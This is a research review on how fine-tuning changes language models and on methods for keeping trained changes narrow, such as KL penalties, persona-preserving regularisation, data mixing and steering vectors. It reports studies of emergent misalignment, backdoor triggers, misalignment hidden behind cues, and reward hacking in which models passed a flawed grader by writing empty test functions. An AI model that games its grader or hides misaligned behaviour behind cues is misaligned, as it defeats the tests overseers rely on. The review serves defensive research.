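In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) argued that fine-tuning mostly leaves a model's existing abilities in place and adds a thin layer on top, which they call a wrapper. If f is the old ability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)) for an input x.

Their clearest case is a small transformer that had learned to count the a's in a string and had hardly ever counted b's. They fine-tuned it to count b's, on strings that always contained one more b than a. It then failed on new strings where this pattern didn't hold, so it had apparently kept counting a's and added one. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's.

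They also tried to revive old abilities by training on the original task again. When pretraining had covered both letters well, this took 100 to 1,000 steps. In the harder case, where the model had relied on the shortcut, it took about 3,000, compared with 4,500 for a model that had never specialised in a's. Even 3,000 steps is far more than the "few gradient steps" in the paper's abstract.

In a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models to stop writing plot twists in children's stories, then trained them to write twists again. The most effective method had cut twists to 12% of stories, and 30 steps of retraining raised this to 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate used in the first fine-tuning. A model never trained on twists went from 12% to 31% in the same number of steps. These percentages appear to be based on 16 stories each. If so, the gap between 44% and 31%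 is two stories. The loss curves are stronger evidence, because the models originally trained on twists quickly reached a lower loss than the others ever did.

Later work supports the idea that the change can be very simple. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a fine-tuned model acts on conclusions that its training data only implied. In many of them, LoRA had in effect added one constant vector to the activations, and training such a vector directly gave the same result. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends this to insecure code, where a single vector again reproduced the trained behaviour. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that, for reasoning trained by RL, one vector in one layer could often recover a substantial part of the improvement from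 full fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning may still do more than hide abilities, and Jain's team found exceptions themselves. With a higher learning rate and no shortcut in the data, fine-tuning changed which letters the model attended to. Models also do worse on pretraining text after fine-tuning on code, but we can't tell from a higher loss alone whether an ability is gone or only hidden. Retraining the model and counting the steps it takes to recover the ability would help settle this.

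### Is a wrapper a rule or a tendency?

A thin change can be either a shared tendency or a rule that applies only to certain prompts, because "thin" describes the size of the change, not when it applies. For example, a rank-1 LoRA adapter has a few thousand parameters and adds γ(A · x)B to a layer's output. If A · x is about the same for every prompt, the adapter produces a shared tendency. If A · x is close to zero except when the prompt mentions food, the adapter produces a rule about food.

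Most of the thin changes that researchers have examined look like tendencies. The letter-counting model kept adding one even when that gave the wrong answer. The vectors that Wang and Engels's team found apply to every input, and a single vector was enough even to produce a backdoor, a behaviour meant to appear only after a trigger. If the backdoor still depended on its trigger, that dependence must have come from the rest of the network. But the students that answered only Michael in German had learned something closer to a rule, because their training included clean examples for other names.

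### Why dispositions spread more easily than facts

A model can learn a disposition through a push that is the same for every prompt, but this works poorly for a set of facts. If an engineer trains a model on 2,000 terse answers, one push towards brevity lowers the loss on all of them. With Berglund's 30 names, a push that ignores the prompt can at best give each name a probability of 1/30, which leaves a loss of 3.4 per name. To do better, the model has to link each name to its own description, and there is no reason to expect such a link to affect other prompts.

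On this view, Sun's experiments produced leaks because each one taught a single keyword. A model can easily fit one sentence about vermilion by making "vermilion" more likely after any mention of colour, and the ordinary data in the same batches would seldom penalise this. Training on 30 strange sentences at once, each with a different colour, would test the explanation. If it is right, each colour should leak much less than it did alone. The researchers did train on two texts together and found no reduction, but those texts had different themes, so their keywords weren't competing.

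Part of the difference comes from how researchers score the results. A model trained on insecure code counts as misaligned if it gives any of a vast number of harmful answers, whereas a model tested on a reversed fact must give one particular name. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the correct name didn't become even slightly more likely after training.

Facts can also shape behaviour when the prompt follows the order of the training text. For example, the model that had read about Pangolin answered in German when prompted under that name. The reversal results suggest that it would have been less likely to name Pangolin if asked which assistant replies in German.

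## Ways to keep a trained change narrow, and their costs

A developer who fine-tunes a model to give terse cooking answers has to keep its tax advice from becoming terse too. There are several ways to do this, but most either limit what the model learns about cooking or leave some unwanted change that ordinary tests miss.

### Measuring the change and its spillover

A tester can measure how narrow a change is by giving the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning, with the same grader. Some questions should cover the training subject, to check that the model learned the task, and others should be unrelated to it. With only unrelated questions, a method that stopped the model learning anything would get a perfect score.

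In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared ways of preventing emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and, separately, on bad legal, medical and security advice, with controls trained on good answers. Training on insecure code raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 0.1% to 4.0%. Training on good code raised it to 1.3%, so the insecurity of the code explains only part of the rise.

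Testers should use several system prompts, including some that share a cue with the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the road trip was changed to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

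Rare behaviour takes many samples to find. If one answer in 250 is misaligned, a tester who reads 100 answers has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none. Activations can reveal changes that sampling misses. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that their toxic persona feature was more active in a model trained to reward hack, even though the model scored 0% on their main misalignment test. The feature was also among the 100 whose activation rose most on the fine-tuning data, so a developer could have found it without writing any misalignment questions. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and an unfamiliar problem would be harder to pick out of a list of 100.

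### Penalising changes in the output

The most direct way to keep a model's answers close to the original's is to add a KL penalty to the loss:

loss = task loss + λ × KL divergence from the original model

Developers usually calculate the penalty on the training examples, where it discourages both wanted and unwanted changes. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, it cut misalignment on unrelated questions by about nine-tenths, but also nearly halved the behaviour the data directly taught.

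Kaczér and colleagues then tested the penalty on harmless tasks. One was algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning got 30% to 38% of these problems right, and fine-tuning with the penalty got at most 1%. On questions in Faroese, which the original model couldn't answer at all, the penalty did no harm (44.6% correct, against 41.6% without it). So the penalty can stop a model learning something that contradicts its earlier behaviour, but it doesn't block everything unfamiliar. They also cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that misalignment spreads after only a little further training without the penalty.

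Zhao and colleagues introduced persona-preserving regularisation, which trains the model under one system prompt but penalises differences from the original model under the default prompt, which has no system message. In the recipe app, answers under the app's own prompt could become terse, while the penalty would keep answers without that prompt close to the original model's.

Zhao and colleagues' main test was the RL coding experiment in which inoculation prompting had only partly reduced cheating. The flawed grader accepted any solution whose own test function ran without an error, so the model could get full marks by defining an empty test. They trained Qwen3-4B under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer, then tested it under that prompt and three others, one of which forbade reward hacking.

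| Training | Reward hacking, range over four prompts | Correct solutions, average over four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.5% |
| RL | 41.8–54.7% | 44.0% |
| RL with a KL penalty under the training prompt | 0% | 40.3% |
| RL with persona-preserving regularisation | 0–0.2% | 44.2% |

Both penalties stopped the hacking, but only persona-preserving regularisation kept the improvement in coding. The drop in hacking is far too large to be due to chance. The gain in coding accuracy is less certain because it is under five points, and results under a single prompt varied by up to six points between runs.

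The KL penalty is averaged over the new model's own answers, so it is very sensitive to answers the original model would almost never write. Suppose the original model cheats once in 10,000 answers and the new one cheats half the time. The KL divergence is 3.9 when averaged over the new model's answers, but only 0.7 when averaged over the original's.

Hacking also disappeared under the programmer prompt, where it still earned full marks and the penalty didn't apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has to find an exploit by chance before RL can reward it, and that the penalty made exploits rarer under every prompt. If so, the method depends on spillover, since holding behaviour fixed under one prompt restrained it under another. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to keep hacking at or below 0.7% under the four test prompts, but the rate was 7.6% under a prompt that described the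 loophole and invited the model to use it. Larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.

In SFT the examples demonstrate the behaviour, so the model doesn't have to discover it, and the penalty confines the behaviour to the training prompt instead of removing it. Without the penalty, reward hacking trained under "You are a helpful assistant" spread fully to other prompts in the same model. The penalty cut the rate under those other prompts from about 70% to 10.7%, but the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 74.2%. Mixing the original model's own answers to the default prompt into the training data had much the same effect.

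That is what the engineer wants for terse recipes, but it could be dangerous if the training data contain something harmful. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice with a fixed session number in the system prompt. When they asked general questions without that number, the penalty reduced the share of misaligned answers from 48.8% to 3.3%. When the number was present, 68.8% of answers were misaligned with the penalty and 57.1% without it. A developer who tested only prompts without the number would think the problem was nearly solved.

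### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

RL tends to keep a model close to the original even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both RL and SFT, and tested its older abilities on six benchmarks. At similar performance on the new task, the RL models lost much less of those abilities. In maths, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop on the benchmarks.

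To find out what predicts forgetting, researchers trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how well it still recognised pictures of clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the task had many perfect solutions. Plotted against the KL divergence from the original model on the new task, forgetting followed the same curve for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (R² of 0.96). The relationship was weaker in the language models (R² of 0.71).

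On the egg question, two solutions can both earn the reward every time but differ in how far they move from the original model. The original model starts its answer with "It" 67% of the time, "Seven" 24% and "Great" 9%. Suppose every answer earns the reward unless it starts with "Great". The closest solution that always earns the reward drops "Great" and keeps the other two in proportion, at 73% and 27%, with a KL divergence of 0.09. SFT on examples that all start with "Seven" also avoids "Great", but its KL divergence is 1.41.

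Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with right-or-wrong rewards reaches the solution closest to the original model, under idealised conditions that a real network doesn't meet. The theorem measures closeness by the KL divergence averaged over the new model's answers, whereas the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence averaged over the original model's answers. The difference probably matters little, because the two versions predicted forgetting almost equally well in the digit network.

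The best evidence for cause in these experiments comes from changing the SFT data. SFT on digit labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL's results. So the answers a model learns from seem to matter more than the algorithm.

Lai and colleagues also reported in 2025 that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, and attributed this to RL making wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training a model only on its own correct answers, without training it against wrong ones, and it retained its abilities about as well as with full RL. A method that trained against another model's wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT. These results favour Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation, that RL causes less forgetting because the model trains on its own answers, although they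 ran this comparison only on the science task.

Training that makes a model forget less can still spread bad habits. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, ordinary RL left coding accuracy intact, but the model hacked 53.6% of the time under the prompt that forbade it. OpenAI's o3-mini also became broadly misaligned when RL rewarded wrong answers. Staying close to the original model helps when there is a good solution nearby. If the reward favours cheating, the nearest high-scoring solution may be a model that cheats. If a task's only right answer contradicts the model's habits, as in the swapped algebra, there is no nearby solution.

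### Limiting how far the model moves

Developers can also limit how far the weights move, by lowering the learning rate or adding a penalty for weight changes. But such a penalty didn't prevent large spillover in the small models Awasthi and colleagues trained. In Shenfeld and colleagues' digit network, three measures of weight change (R² of 0.34 to 0.58) predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did. One of them weighted each change by how sensitive the old task was to it, which should improve the prediction if the changes are small enough for a quadratic approximation to hold.

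Kaczér and colleagues penalised the distance between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the training data, but misalignment on unrelated questions hardly changed.

Awasthi and colleagues conclude that developers need to control the direction of an update as well as its size. Orthogonal gradient descent, a method from research on learning tasks in sequence, controls the direction by removing the part of each update that would change protected outputs.

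In the three-weight linear model, we can keep the output for (1,0,1) unchanged by subtracting half of that input from the update direction (1,1,0), which leaves (½, 1, −½). Moving along this direction until the model fits the example gives (1/3, 2/3, −1/3), the slightly more distant solution that has no side effect.

The developer has to decide in advance which outputs to protect, and each one limits what the model can still learn. If we also protect the output for (0,1,−1), the model can't learn the example, because the example's input, (1,1,0), is the sum of the two protected inputs. If a network's outputs aren't linear in its weights, the directions to avoid also change during training.

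### Mixing in ordinary data and filtering out risky data

Mixing ordinary examples into the fine-tuning data can help a model keep its old behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues added harmless instructions and answers equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data. Misalignment on unrelated questions fell from an average of 18.8% to 2.2%, and the model still learned the behaviour in the training data. But as they added more harmless examples, more of the answers became incoherent.

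They got better results by choosing examples that a misaligned model finds unusually hard to predict. For each candidate, they calculated

score = (average loss of misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / loss of the aligned model

plus a small constant in the denominator to stop very low losses from dominating. If the losses are 1.5 and 1.0, the score is 0.5. In the mixture of characters, high-scoring answers are strong evidence against the malicious ones. The misaligned models used for scoring had trained on other subjects, so the method doesn't require a developer to know what is wrong with the new data. Many top-scoring examples were refusals, which made the model's general answers less coherent, so the researchers removed them.

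But mixing in ordinary data can also hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found this in GPT-4o, and the effect was larger in GPT-4.1. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, 31.2% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for a Python string, compared with at most 2.1% on plain questions. Clean examples can also strengthen the link between a cue and a bad behaviour, as in homeopathic learning. More bad data doesn't always make the hidden misalignment worse. On a question about what the model would wish for, GPT-4o's misalignment rate under the coding prompt rose and then fell as the share of insecure code increased.

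Minegishi and colleagues reduced misalignment by filtering out the training examples whose features lay closest to harmful ones. This can catch a harmful example that looks innocent, but it depends on having identified the right features. It would be a poor defence against the individually harmless answers that gave a model Hitler's character. Filtering also can't help when the wanted examples carry the unwanted trait. All 2,000 cooking answers are terse, so removing the terse ones would leave no training data.

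### Steering during training

Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, also proposed using them to prevent a change. During training, the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait, such as evil, to the activations at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, v the persona vector and α the strength. The developer stops adding the vector once training ends.

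Adding v to make a model more evil during training can help keep it good. If fitting the bad answers requires a shift along v, the added vector already supplies it, so the gradient pushes the weights less in that direction. Inoculation prompting does something similar with a written request. The same mechanism may explain why Drake and Eberstadt got more misalignment when they steered a model away from a misaligned direction during training, since the weights then had to change more to fit the same answers.

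Kaczér and colleagues compared this method with the others. These are averages over their four harmful datasets:

| Method | Misaligned answers, unrelated questions | Misaligned answers, training subject | Incoherent answers, unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Penalty on activation distance | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
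| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| 5% ordinary data, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% ordinary data, chosen by score | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| Steering with the evil vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |

A high rate in the training subject counts as a success here because it shows that the method let the model learn from the data. By that standard, the chosen data did best overall. Steering did slightly better on unrelated questions but interfered with learning from the advice datasets. After training on bad legal advice, for example, the rate in that subject was 3.9% with steering and 22.7% without. Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences mean little. The ranking of the methods could also change on prompts that contain cues from the training data, where mixing is known to do badly.

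Under RL, steering stopped the model from improving at the task. Ordinary RL raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on school maths problems from 66% to 91%, but with weak steering accuracy stayed at 66%, and with stronger steering it fell to 38%. In SFT the examples stay the same whatever vector the developer adds, but in RL the model has to write its own answers while the vector distorts its activations, so it probably had few good answers to learn from. Adding batches of ordinary SFT data didn't hurt RL.

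### Does repair remove the change or cover it?

A developer who discovers misalignment after training can try to reverse it with good examples. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took GPT-4o after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, and that remainder came from a single ambiguous answer. Good health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5%. (The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, while 35 steps of four make 140.)

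On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but after 180 steps some kinds were still above their original levels. The model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another subject mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behaviour, while data from the same subject does more to reverse the original training.

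Dubiński and colleagues tested whether misalignment remained after much longer corrective training. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chat examples. Misalignment on plain questions was close to zero. When the system prompt asked for a Python string, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o had a rate of zero.

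The repair removed most of the misalignment that these tests can detect, but some still appeared when a cue was present. The same cue produced far more misalignment after mixing, even when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. The comparison doesn't control for the amount of benign data, but it suggests that benign examples may reduce misalignment more when they come last.

A low rate of misaligned answers doesn't show that the repair has erased the underlying change. On the wrapper account, an old behaviour can remain in the network after it stops appearing. One test is to train the repaired model and an untouched copy on a few bad examples and compare how quickly each becomes misaligned. The good and bad answers need to match in length, because Rao and colleagues found that a difference in length alone can make a repair look more durable than it is.

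### Choosing between the methods

The right choice depends on whether the developer wants to confine a useful habit or get rid of a harmful one.

| Method | What it holds fixed | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on the training data | Output probabilities on the training prompts | Misalignment fell from 18.8% to 1.6% (Kaczér and colleagues) | Blocks tasks that contradict old habits |
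| Persona-preserving regularisation | Output probabilities under the default prompt | Reward hacking in RL fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, with accuracy kept (Zhao and colleagues) | In SFT, harmful behaviour remains under the training prompt |
| RL on the model's own answers | Nothing explicitly, but it favours solutions close to the original | Less forgetting than SFT at equal performance (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Spreads bad habits if the reward favours them |
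| Penalty on weight movement | Distance from the original weights | Reduced movement in small models (Awasthi and colleagues) | Large spillover from small movements |
| Mixing in ordinary data | Behaviour on the added examples | With chosen data, misalignment fell to 1.0% and learning was intact (Kaczér and colleagues) | Misalignment returns with cues from the bad data |
| Filtering by features | Nothing during training; it removes risky examples beforehand | Less misalignment after removing examples near harmful features (Minegishi and colleagues) | Misses sets of examples that are harmful only together |
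| Steering with a persona vector | Nothing explicitly, but it reduces the pressure to learn one trait | Misalignment fell to 0.8% in SFT (Kaczér and colleagues) | Prevents learning in RL |
| Repair with good examples | Nothing; it trains the model back afterwards | Misalignment fell to 0.1% in 35 steps (Wang and colleagues) | Some misalignment survives behind cues (Dubiński and colleagues) |
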